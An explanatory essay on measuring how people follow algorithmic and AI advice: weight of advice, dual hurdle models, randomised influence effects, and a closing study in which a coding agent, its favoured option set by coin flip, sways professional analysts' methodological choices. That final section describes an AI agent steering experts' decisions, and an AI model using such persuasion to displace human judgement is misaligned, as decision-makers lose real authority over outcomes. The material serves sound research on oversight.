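# How People Follow Algorithmic Advice, and How to Tell Who Made the Decision

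## Advice, delegation and authority: what the words mean

Managers, judges, caseworkers and ministers have the right to make certain decisions, and they increasingly make them with a recommendation already on the screen. A recommendation is an answer that an algorithm or AI model proposes and that a person may accept or reject, such as a risk score or a paragraph from a chat assistant. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and lawyers all study how people respond to recommendations. It is much easier to count how often people follow a recommendation than to find out whether those who followed it had weighed it or had simply handed the decision over.

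### Four officers and one set of records

For example, a benefits officer might have to decide whether to pay a claim. A statistical model gives the claim a fraud-risk score of high or low. A high score amounts to a recommendation to refuse the claim, and a low score amounts to a recommendation to pay it. The officer sees the score before she decides, and she has the authority to make the decision.

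She might read the file and weigh the score, treating a high one as one ground for suspicion and refusing some claims she would otherwise have paid. She might ignore the score and rule on the file alone. She might sign off on whatever the model recommends. Or she might read the file, make up her own mind, and find that the score supports her decision, in which case she would have ruled the same way without the model.

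An auditor who later opens the records finds a score and a ruling for each claim. Over a long run of claims, the auditor can usually identify the officer who ignores the score, because her rulings will sometimes differ from the scores. The other three officers can leave identical records. Suppose the model scores 20 of 100 claims high. The figures below are invented.

| The officer | Agreement rate | Refusals among the 20 high-score claims | Refusals if the same 20 had scored low | Influence effect |
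|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the score | 100% | 20 | 12 | 40 points |
| Ignores it | 80% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Signs off whatever it is | 100% | 20 | 0 | 100 points |
| Would have ruled the same way | 100% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the recommendation, whatever the reason. The influence effect is how much changing the recommendation changes the probability of a choice, in this case the drop in refusals when a high score becomes a low one. The auditor can compute the agreement rate from the records but not the influence effect, because each claim received only one score and nobody knows what the officer would have done with the other.

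The first officer is taking advice. She treats the recommendation as one piece of evidence and weighs it against her own information. The officer who signs everything is delegating, which means letting the system's answer stand as the decision. People can delegate by explicit choice or drift into it by approving answers without weighing them. Augmentation is the wider term for any use of AI in which the system informs the judgement but the person still forms it.

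All four officers have formal authority, the recognised right to make or overrule the decision. Practical authority is effective control over what is decided. Economists call this real authority, and have a model of how different people can come to hold the two kinds. The officer who signs everything still has formal authority, but has lost practical authority to the people who built the model and chose the cut-off for a high score.

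The influence effect does not measure practical authority directly. The first officer's 40 points could come from weighing every claim carefully, but they could equally come from signing without reading on busy days, when 8 of the 20 high-score claims arrive, and reading the other 12 closely.

Psychologists can recover part of what the records leave out with an experiment called the judge-advisor system, which dates from 1995. One participant, the judge, answers a question, often a numerical one such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an advisor's answer and gives a second, final answer, which counts as hers however much she relied on the advice. The weight of advice is how far she moved from her first answer towards the advisor's, as a fraction of the gap between them. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, used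 this method to compare advice from algorithms, human experts and "human-in-the-loop" systems that combine the two.

In the benefits office, the equivalent would be a provisional ruling that the officer writes down before seeing the score. If she then changed her ruling to match the advice, the record would still not show whether she found the advice convincing or stopped thinking once she saw it.

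### Raz on advice and authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described the difference between those two states of mind. We weigh most reasons against each other. A friend's advice to take the train is one reason among others, and the fare or the weather may outweigh it. On Raz's account, a directive from a legitimate authority is both a reason to do something and a reason not to act on other considerations that one would otherwise have weighed. He calls such a reason pre-emptive. The other considerations still exist, but they no longer count towards the decision. A directive may not displace every consideration, however. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a manager's instruction displaces an employee's view that some other task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous. Raz thinks it makes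 sense to surrender one's judgement where one does better by following than by working things out alone. In *The Obligation to Obey* (1985), he imagines using tools at work that could injure passers-by. He ought to obey the safety rules because the government experts who wrote them have much more reliable judgement than he does.

An officer who weighs a high score considers it along with the bank statements and the interview notes. If she defers to the score, she uses it in place of that evidence, so nothing in the statements can change her ruling, even though they are still in the file. Her rate of agreement with the model doesn't show which she is doing, because an officer who weighs the score may agree with it every time if it is good evidence and the files contain little else. The difference would show in her ruling on an unusual file, such as one with proof that the model had confused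 two claimants with the same name.

Calling the score "advice" does not settle which of these is going on. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes a later passage in which Raz holds that people benefit from expert advice only if they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence. People can also defer to something that has no authority over them. McMyler argues that authority in Raz's sense involves issuing directives, so someone who copies a neighbour's gardening techniques is not obeying the neighbour, who has not told her to do anything. The officer has no duty to obey a fraud score either, but if she treats it as settling the matter, she has delegated the decision.

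An automatic but defeasible habit of obeying is a middle position. The philosopher Travis Quigley, writing about obedience to the state, distinguishes this habit from exclusionary deference and argues that it is likely to lead to better outcomes. An officer has this habit if she signs automatically but would stop at a glaring error. She is delegating on ordinary files, but whether she has delegated completely depends on how she would handle a file with a glaring error, which she may never see.

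A single ruling doesn't show whether the officer weighed the score or deferred to it. Raz distinguishes obeying a law from conforming to it. A conscientious person refrains from murder for reasons unrelated to the statute, and so conforms without obeying, but someone who refrains only out of respect for the law behaves the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the state requires only conformity, whatever the motive. An audit that compares rulings with scores likewise measures only conformity. To tell weighing from deferring, one has to know how the officer would have ruled on the same file with a different score, and on a different file with the same score.

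(Philosophers also use the phrase "practical authority", but for authority over what people do as opposed to what they believe. That is a separate idea from effective control over a decision.)

### Following, following wisely, and deciding

People discussing AI advice often confuse three questions: whether an officer followed a score, whether she was wise to follow it, and who decided the claim. Answering one does not answer the others.

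Whether an officer followed advice depends on what she did and what caused her to do it. The agreement rate is a poor guide because it includes coincidence. An officer who would have made the same rulings without the advice has an agreement rate of 100%, even though she followed none of it. The influence effect excludes this coincidental agreement.

Whether she was wise depends on how often the model is right, how often she is right, and how well she can tell its good answers from its bad ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) sets this out as a formula. Let *h* be the chance that the human is right alone and *a* the chance that the AI is right. Let *H* be the share of correct advice she takes when her own answer was wrong, and *F* the share of wrong advice she takes when her own answer was right. Her accuracy with advice is then

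*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*)*aH*

The first term covers claims that she and the model both get right, the second covers claims on which she rightly rejects the model's advice, and the third covers claims on which the advice corrects her mistake. Multiplying the chances assumes that her errors and the model's are unrelated.

Suppose an officer is right 70% of the time and a model is right 80% of the time. She stays at 70% if she never follows the model against her own view, and reaches 80% if she always does. If she follows it in a random half of their disagreements, she is right 75% of the time, which is worse than always following it. But if she accepts 80% of the advice that would correct her and only 30% of the advice that would mislead her, she reaches 85%, which is better than the model alone.

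The 75% case is a numerical version of Raz's argument for deference. In a passage that Lackey (2018) quotes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Raz imagines first making up his own mind and then adding some weight to the authority's answer, which is almost the same as the judge-advisor procedure. His rate of mistakes falls to the authority's level where he adopts its answer but stays as high as before where he keeps his own, so he can match the authority only by deferring every time. Raz's condition is that no other relevant information is available, and this can easily fail in a benefits office. The officer may have interviewed the claimant, and her private information (what she knows about the case that the algorithm does not) could lift her from 75% to 85%.

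Lackey also objects that someone who has let an authority's word replace all her other evidence has no grounds left for rejecting an obviously false statement. Lackey therefore prefers to treat experts as advisors. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) takes the same position on machines, arguing that a reliable system's output should add to the user's own reasons rather than replace them.

Under the rule that Lange derives from this, the user still defers by default, but holds back if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Over a run of ordinary claims, an officer who applied this rule conscientiously would make the same rulings as one who signed everything.

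An officer can also be wise to follow the model without deciding any of the claims herself. If she is right 70% of the time and the model is right 80% of the time, signing off on every recommendation raises her accuracy by ten percentage points. That may be a sensible policy, but it is still delegation. She decided only to adopt the policy. In the terms of *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), that is a second-order decision, which concerns how to make a choice, rather than a first-order decision, which concerns the choice itself (pay or refuse).

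The same paper, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, treats deciding whether to act on an AI recommendation as a form of delegation. That is too broad for the benefits office, because it groups an officer who weighs the score with one who just signs off on it. An officer whose second-order decision is to consult the score and then judge for herself still makes the first-order decision.

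The division of labour also does not show who made the decision. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) separates delegating execution from delegating governance, meaning control over such things as the goal, the criteria and the final judgement. A model could assemble every document and draft the letter while the officer kept governance. But if a model determined what counts as suspicious, the officer would lose a good deal of governance, even if the model did very little of the work.

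Members of the public seem to make similar distinctions. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should carry out, how closely people should stay involved, how much leadership the AI should have, and who should keep authority over consequential decisions. But *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they retain final approval.

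British benefits administration shows how much depends on where a score enters the process. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to assess requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, before paying them. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes almost the reverse of the example. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the information and approves or declines each request. The employee receives no risk rating and does not know that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in control cases, so that a referral is not itself a recommendation to refuse.

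An official cannot defer to a score she never sees. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, a campaign group's account of pressing the department for three years, likewise concludes that the human appears to determine the status of the claim. Hiding the score also makes the model easier to evaluate. DWP says the model is about three times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraud risk, based on what the human reviewers decided in each group. If those reviewers had seen the scores, the figure would partly have measured their deference.

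The model influences an earlier step, the choice of whose request gets a closer look. DWP states that a human makes all payment decisions, yet in the same record it compares delays with those for requests "approved automatically", and it is hard to see what an official weighed in those cases. In some local councils, the score also affects what goes into a claimant's file before an officer weighs it. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, a low score may mean that officials ask only for copies of documents, while a high one can lead to demands for originals, follow-up calls and home visits.

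## Measuring how far a judgement moves toward advice

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant answers the same question before and after seeing advice. Researchers often pay her according to how accurate her final answer is.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives two reasons for collecting a first answer. Participants who have made their own prediction are less likely to adopt the advice without thinking about the question. Researchers can also compare how well a participant did with how well she could have done by combining her own answer and the advice in the best possible way.

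As a formula, the weight of advice is

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a benefits officer has to estimate how many hours a claimant worked last month. She reads the file and says 30, a model estimates 60, and she settles on 45. She has moved 15 hours out of a possible 30, so her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 30 and 1 if she had adopted the model's 60. Writing *w* for the weight, the same formula can be rearranged as

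final answer = *w* × advice + (1 − *w*) × first answer

so a weight of 0.5 means that she took the average of the two estimates.

Whether a high weight is a reason for concern depends on the quality of the advice. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) points out that averaging usually gives the most accurate result when the two people are equally accurate, which makes 0.5 a sensible benchmark for advice from a peer. The benchmark is higher for a better advisor and lower for a worse one. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) uses the weight of advice to measure overreliance, but in its experiment some participants see only the highest or lowest result from a set of possible analyses, and giving heavy weight to such an extreme result is a reason for concern.

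### Advice from people and from algorithms

On average, people move less than halfway toward advice from another person, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) put the usual average at 0.2 to 0.3 of the way, citing early experiments by Harvey and Fischer (1997) and by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), among others. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* cites a later meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues (2023) that found an average of 0.39.

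In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people discount advice from an algorithm even more than advice from other people. In their first experiment, participants guessed the weight of a man in a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. The researchers told some participants that the estimate came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the estimate was the average of guesses from an earlier study and averaging is a simple algorithm. They then repeated the comparison with other questions.

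| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" label | Weight of advice, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How heavy the man in the photograph was | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Where a song would place in the US charts that week | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one person would like another as a romantic partner | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph again, with the human advice from a single participant | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

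Participants gave more weight to the same number when they thought an algorithm had produced it. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the romance experiment, the researchers expected, on average, that participants would give more weight to human advice.

However, participants still underused the algorithm. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one person chosen at random from a pool of 314, while the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of all 314. Logg and colleagues argue that the ideal weights were 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm. Participants actually gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so they fell short by 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm.

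Seventy US national security professionals gave less weight to advice of either kind than 301 members of the public did. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the public's.

In one of the experiments, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, and this choice replaced weight of advice as the measure. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, and when it was their own, 66% did. They chose before making an estimate or seeing the information they would base it on, so the choice was closer to delegation than to taking advice.

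### Where the fraction breaks down

The formula works well when the first answer and the advice are far apart, but its results can be hard to interpret when they are close. Suppose the officer first says 58 hours, the model estimates 60, and her final answer is 62. Her weight of advice is 4/2, or 2. Taken literally, this means she gave the model's estimate a weight of 2 and her own a weight of −1, which isn't something a person would do. She probably noticed something in the file when she looked again. If she had gone down to 57, the weight would have been −0.5.

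Even weights between 0 and 1 are unreliable when her first estimate is close to the model's. If she moves one hour toward the model's estimate, her weight of advice is 0.5 when the two estimates started two hours apart, but about 0.03 when they started 30 hours apart. If her first estimate was already 60, the same as the model's, the formula divides by zero and the weight of advice is undefined.

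Values outside the range are uncommon, perhaps less than 5% of cases according to a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal, quoted in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*. Some researchers, including Logg and colleagues, truncate them, changing anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0. Others drop cases in which the gap is very small. Both methods have drawbacks. Truncation, for example, counts the officer who ended at 62 as having fully adopted the advice, although she rejected the model's figure.

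These choices may not matter much in practice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants play city managers who forecast things like the number of applications to a grant programme. They calculated the average weight with and without truncation, and with minimum gaps ranging from anything above zero to ten units. The average was always 0.38 or 0.39 for advice labelled "enterprise AI", and ranged from 0.42 to 0.45 for advice labelled "human expert".

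Dropping the cases in which the advice matches the first answer is harder to defend, because advice can affect people without moving their estimates. Schultze et al. (2015) found that the closer the advice was to someone's first opinion, the more it increased their confidence in their final one, and that this could happen even when the advice got zero weight. If the model confirms an officer's estimate, the officer might stop looking for payslips. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* proposes a measure that includes such effects by using the probabilities people assign to all possible answers as well as their best guess. An officer who stayed at 60 hours but became much surer of it would then count as having used the advice.

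The formula also treats the whole revision as an effect of the advice. People sometimes change their minds just because someone asks them a question twice, and a standard judge-advisor experiment has no group that answers twice without seeing advice.

### One average, several kinds of behaviour

Suppose ten officers all start at 30 hours and see a model's advice of 60. If they all combine the two estimates and settle on 45, their average weight on the advice is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if five stay at 30 and five copy the model's 60, even though none of them has combined the estimates.

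Real data often look like a mixture of the two offices. Schultze et al. (2018) report that in an experiment by Soll and Larrick (2009), some participants frequently ignored advice, others consistently averaged it with their own estimates, and others did a bit of both. The average across participants is therefore a poor guide to how any individual behaves.

Himmelstein and Budescu describe a model that separates these behaviours, which Himmelstein calls the dual hurdle model. A person who receives advice first does one of three things: she declines it (a weight of 0), adopts it (a weight of 1) or compromises. Only if she compromises does she go on to choose a weight between 0 and 1. The average weight is then

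average weight = *A* + *C* × *m*

where *A* is the share of cases in which people adopt the advice, *C* is the share in which they compromise, and *m* is the average weight when they compromise. If people decline 40% of the time, adopt 10% of the time and otherwise meet the advisor halfway, the average is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.35. A group that declined 65% of the time and adopted 35% of the time would have the same average without anyone compromising.

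The statistical version estimates how each of these quantities is separately affected by factors such as the source of the advice or its distance from the first answer. Himmelstein and Budescu applied it to the data from *Algorithm appreciation* and found that the "algorithm" label changed what people did at the first stage but did not explain how far those who compromised moved. The professionals, who had seemed to discount all advice, were also more likely to adopt it outright when it came from an algorithm.

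Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and Gerstenberg (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Do humans trust advice more if it comes from ai?*, using a model that also treats whether people respond to advice separately from how much they use it. Participants' beliefs about the AI's performance affected whether they accepted its advice, but once they accepted it, they treated it much like advice from other people.

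Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, fitted the dual hurdle model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Overall, people compromised most often and relatively rarely adopted the advice in full. The results varied a lot between studies, and in some of them people declined advice more often than they compromised.

Himmelstein and Budescu describe declining or adopting advice as low-effort decisions and compromising as a high-effort one. This is plausible on average, but the weight doesn't measure effort. An officer with a weight of 1 may have checked the payslips or never opened the file. Someone could also choose the midpoint every time without thinking.

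### Regression weights, switch rates and signed change

Researchers can fit one weight to all the answers at once instead of calculating a weight for each answer and averaging. They choose the *w* that best predicts final answers from first answers and advice. This avoids dividing by tiny gaps between the first answer and the advice, and cases with small gaps have little effect on the fit.

It can also give a very different result. Liu and Sinchaisri used both methods on the same rounds of their forecasting game:

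| Label on the advice | Average weight of advice | Regression weight |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The regression counts each case in proportion to the square of the gap. Suppose a participant ignores advice that is 10 units away and moves 60 units toward advice that is 100 units away. Her average weight is 0.3, but her regression weight is 0.59, because the second case counts a hundred times as much as the first. The higher regression weights suggest that participants in the game moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when they started far from it.

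The label with the highest weight also depends on the method. Both rankings are weak evidence, because the 95% interval for the enterprise AI regression weight runs from 0.42 to 0.79 and none of the differences between the average weights is statistically significant. But a reader who saw only one column could easily conclude, depending on which one, that people in this game mostly followed the AI or mostly didn't follow it.

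Regression can also estimate the weight given to each of several advisors, while the simple formula can include only one. When participants saw both AI recommendations together, the fitted weights were 0.37 for enterprise AI, 0.28 for personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast.

With enough answers from each participant, researchers can also estimate individual weights. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) does this in an experiment where participants looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Participants who were more confident in their own judgement gave the AI less weight, and those who believed the AI was more accurate gave it more.

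Many official decisions are choices between two options, such as paying or refusing, rather than numbers. If the officer agrees with the model from the start, her weight is undefined. If she disagrees, her weight is 1 when she switches to the model's advice and 0 when she doesn't. Her average weight is therefore the share of disagreements in which she changed her mind, which researchers call a switch rate or switch fraction.

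The switch rate depends on whether the denominator is all cases or only disagreements. If an officer disagrees with the model on 20 of 100 claims and switches on 10 of them, she has switched on half of her disagreements but on only 10% of all claims. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which gave participants advice from panels of several AIs on 50 prediction tasks, counts the times participants changed their answer to match the AI. It also measures how often participants who started out right kept their answer against wrong advice, and how often those who started out wrong switched to correct advice. These two rates correspond to 1 − *F* and *H* in the accuracy formula from the previous section.

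Ordered options fall between numbers and yes/no choices. An officer might rate a claim from 1 (clearly ineligible) to 5 (clearly eligible). Her change can be measured by the number of steps she moves, counted as positive toward the advice and negative away from it. If she starts at 2 and the advice is 5, moving to 3 scores +1 and moving to 1 scores −1. This signed change involves no division, so small gaps don't produce absurd values. But someone who starts one step from the advice can move only one step toward it, and the step from 2 to 3 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. Averages are therefore comparable only between groups that started in similar places.

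In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants divide a pension among eleven products, see a portfolio that a GPT model recommends, and can then revise their own. A participant could move toward the recommendation on some products and away from it on others, so researchers must choose how to measure the distance between two portfolios before they can say how far she moved. The experiment also varies whether the recommended portfolio comes with a written rationale, so researchers can separate the effect of the numbers from that of the explanation.

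### Asking first or showing the advice at once

Outside the laboratory, people often see the recommendation before forming a view. If an officer opens a file with the model's estimate already on the screen, researchers have no first answer from which to calculate the weight of advice.

Researchers can still measure the effect of advice on a group by comparing it with a similar group that answers without advice. Suppose officers without advice give an average of 30 hours, and officers who see an estimate of 60 from the beginning give an average of 48. The advice has moved the average 18 of the 30 hours between the unadvised average and the estimate, which is a group weight of 0.6. Researchers can't tell from this weight how far any individual officer moved.

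Results from judge-advisor experiments may not carry over to offices that show the advice at once. People who commit to an answer before seeing the advice might defend it, while people who see the advice first might build their whole judgement around the number on the screen.

The most direct evidence suggests that it makes little difference whether people answer before seeing the advice or see it from the start. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (Introzzi, 2025), a doctoral thesis, compared these sequential and concurrent designs, using Google's Gemini, a multimodal AI model, as the advisor. Both designs improved people's accuracy by similar amounts, and people relied on the AI to a similar extent in each. This is one study, and similar averages in an experiment don't rule out a difference for an officer at the end of a long day of routine files.

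People who are more confident in their first answer seem less likely to adopt an AI's answer instead. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, and found an odds ratio of 0.58 between confidence and adopting the AI's answer (1 would mean no relationship). The analysis was exploratory and involved only 27 people. Because all of them gave a first answer, it can't show whether asking for one made them more stubborn.

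First answers in experiments may also differ from the judgements people would make alone. Rebholz and Hütter (2022), in *The advice less taken*, point out that participants in traditional studies know in advance that they will get advice. Someone who expects advice may put less thought into her first answer, and then have good reason to move far from it. Liu and Sinchaisri gave people a reason to try on the first forecast by basing a quarter of each round's score on it and the rest on the final one.

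Advice can also affect whether people answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. In one experiment, participants saw an AI model's response next to each of six questions and were free to leave any of them unanswered. The weight of advice would not capture this effect, because someone who would have said "I don't know" has no first number to move from. In the benefits office, an officer who would have asked for more documents might instead enter an estimate.

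### When the advisor is a chat assistant

In several recent experiments on "AI advice", no AI model gives advice live. Liu and Sinchaisri chose all the recommendations in their game beforehand and told participants that they came from an AI or a human expert. Participants gave the advice average weights of 0.38 to 0.44, close to the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across earlier judge-advisor studies. However, the AI and human labels appeared on different forecasting tasks in a fixed order, so the game can't show whether an AI label changes how much people follow advice.

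The weight of advice doesn't measure whether people seek advice in the first place. They have to open a chat assistant and ask it something before they can follow its recommendation. In some rounds of the same game, participants could see the personal AI's forecast only if they typed in a code before time ran out. They obtained the forecast in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters, and in 20% when it had ten characters and they had only eight seconds. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it, and three obtained it every time. If people consult an assistant half the time and give its advice a weight of 0.4 when they do, the average weight over all their decisions is 0.2.

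In a real conversation, it may not be clear what number to put into the formula as the advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) studied people who decided how much money to give to charity after talking to a human or an AI model. When the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Yet final donations did not differ between people who had talked to the model, people who had talked to a human, and people who had received no advice. The paper argues that a model's answers in isolation may not carry over to conversations, where the user also shapes what it recommends, so £97 may be the wrong number to enter even though it seems a reasonable choice.

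Asking people what they thought of the advice doesn't solve the problem. The participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed what they gave. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, also found that people's preference for one source over the other did not predict whether or how they used its advice.

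## Measuring influence by randomising the advice

Researchers who control the recommendation can measure its effect without asking anyone to answer before seeing it. They randomly assign people to see one of two recommendations on the same case, then compare what the two groups decide.

### Agreement without influence

Suppose that 80% of officers would pay a particular claim after reading only the file, and 85% pay it when a model also recommends payment. The 85% agreement rate overstates how much officers defer to the model, because 80% would have paid without the advice. The recommendation raised the share who pay by only 5 percentage points.

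The influence effect compares two opposite recommendations. For a choice between options A and B, it is

influence effect = P(choose A | advice A) − P(choose A | advice B)

where P(choose A | advice A) is the probability that someone chooses A after a recommendation of A. If 85% of officers pay when the model recommends paying and 70% pay when it recommends refusing, the influence effect is 15 points. The recommendation to pay accounts for 5 of those points and the recommendation to refuse for the other 10.

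Office records can't supply these two probabilities. The officer who ignores the fraud score refused 10 of the 20 claims that scored high. Since she agreed with the score on 80 of her 100 claims, she must have refused 10 of the 80 that scored low. Her refusal rate is 50% for high scores and 12.5% for low ones, a gap of 37.5 points, although the score had no influence on her. The gap arises because the score and her own reading of the file depend on much of the same evidence. If a coin flip decides which recommendation an officer sees, the recommendation is unrelated to what is in the file, so any gap beyond chance comes from the recommendation.

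The coin flip also gives the agreement rate a known baseline. Someone who pays no attention to random advice will agree with it half the time. If half the recommendations are for A and half for B, then

agreement rate = ½ × P(choose A | advice A) + ½ × [1 − P(choose A | advice B)] = ½ + ½ × influence effect

An agreement rate of 50% therefore means no influence, and a rate of 75% means an influence effect of 50 points. In ordinary office records, a 75% agreement rate could occur with any influence effect from zero upwards.

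### Who would have chosen what

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, analyse advice in terms of "potential decisions", the decisions one person would make on one case under each possible recommendation, including those she never sees.

With two options and two recommendations, there are four types of response. A person may choose A whatever the advice, choose B whatever the advice, follow the advice, or do the opposite. The type describes how a person responds in a particular case. An officer might refuse a claim with forged payslips whatever the model recommends, but follow the model on a claim she is unsure about.

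People who always choose A add equally to both probabilities in the influence effect, and people who always choose B add to neither, so both groups drop out of the subtraction. What remains is

influence effect = share who follow the advice − share who do the reverse

If 30% follow the advice and 10% do the opposite, the effect is 20 percentage points. If 25% do each, the effect is zero, even though half of the decisions depended on the advice.

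McLaughlin and Spiess exclude this possibility by assuming monotonicity, meaning that a recommendation can move someone only toward the recommended option. The influence effect then equals the share of decisions that the advice settled, which are those that would have gone the other way if the advice had been the opposite. They borrow the assumption from instrumental variables, a method economists use when people do not always follow their assignment in a trial. The officers who follow the advice correspond to patients who take a drug only if the trial assigns it to them.

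The assumption is reasonable if people think the advisor knows something. It fails for an officer who resents the model enough to rule against it, or who finds its argument so weak that she decides the opposite way. If there are such officers, the influence effect understates how many others followed the advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess also include cases where the algorithm makes no recommendation. Under monotonicity, a person's response then depends only on what she would decide with no recommendation and whether she complies when she gets one. This divides the followers into two groups. The shares below are invented, but they reproduce the 80%, 85% and 70% of the earlier example.

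| Type of response | Share of officers | No advice | Advice to pay | Advice to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays whatever the advice | 70% | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Refuses whatever the advice | 15% | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Follows advice, would pay without it | 10% | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Follows advice, would refuse without it | 5% | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Total who pay | | 80% | 85% | 70% |

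An experiment with three random groups could estimate the share of officers in each of the four types, but it could not identify which officers belong to each type. An officer who pays after being advised to pay could be any type except the one that always refuses.

A large influence effect isn't good or bad in itself. In McLaughlin and Spiess's framework, the value of a recommendation algorithm is the result of carrying out its recommendations directly, plus whatever people gain or lose by departing from them. They tested this in an online experiment where each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. They randomly varied which algorithm gave the recommendations. The best results came from an algorithm designed on the assumption that recommendations affect people's decisions only when they are uncertain. Participants who used it did better than both people without advice and the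 best algorithm alone.

The influence effect also leaves out any effect that both recommendations share. For example, seeing an AI's answer could make people reluctant to say "I don't know", whether the AI recommends A or B. Researchers need a group without advice to detect this.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

A benefits office can't ethically give claimants high fraud scores at random. Researchers can avoid this problem by using invented cases and questions with two defensible answers, so that neither recommendation is a mistake.

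*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial of this kind. Fifty professional analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes and runs code. All of them had experience in causal inference, which means working out from data whether one thing causes another. Anthropic's accompanying post, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that in such work the agent does the coding and calculation while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

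The analysts studied a fictional farming cooperative that ran an advisory programme for its members. They had to work out whether the programme raised productivity and recommend either rolling it out to every member or discontinuing it. To do this, each analyst had to make four decisions about method. The options below come from the study's design, as reproduced in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026). The agreement rates come from *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями*, a Ukrainian news report by OBOZ.UA. The last column is calculated with the formula above, assuming the coin flips came out roughly even.

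| Decision | The two options | Agreement with the agent | Implied influence effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or each farm equally | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare farms | Adjusting for differences in levels, or comparing changes over time (difference-in-differences) | 82% | 64 points |
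| Which farms to assess | The full membership, or only enrolled farms | 81% | 62 points |

A cooperative has to choose how to weight its farms based on its goals, because the data don't determine the weights. Weighting by production makes sense if it cares about its total harvest, and counting each farm equally makes sense if it cares about its typical member.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The researchers call this the agent's lean, and the analysts did not know about it. The agent was told to make the best honest case for its option, without misrepresenting the data. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, the agent also had to give up that option if the evidence contradicted it.

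Researchers usually study overreliance with questions that have a right answer, because otherwise they couldn't call a recommendation wrong. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that many decisions in expert work have no such answer. The influence effect can be measured without one, because it depends only on whether the choice changes with the advice.

Across the four decisions, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time and the other option 14% of the time, so the formula gives an influence effect of 86 − 14, or 72 percentage points. If no analyst chose an option because the agent favoured the other one, the coin flips determined about 72% of the decisions. The other 28% would have gone the same way whichever option the agent favoured, and half of those matched the agent by chance.

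Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option, and 6% of the time when it favoured the one they had already picked. The researchers' main estimate of the difference is 53 percentage points.

The 6% is a rough baseline for how often analysts changed their minds without any disagreement from the agent. The agent's agreement may have discouraged them from changing their minds, so the figure might have been higher with no advice. It may also include a few analysts who abandoned an option because the agent's case for it put them off, which would break the assumption that advice never pushes anyone away from the option it recommends.

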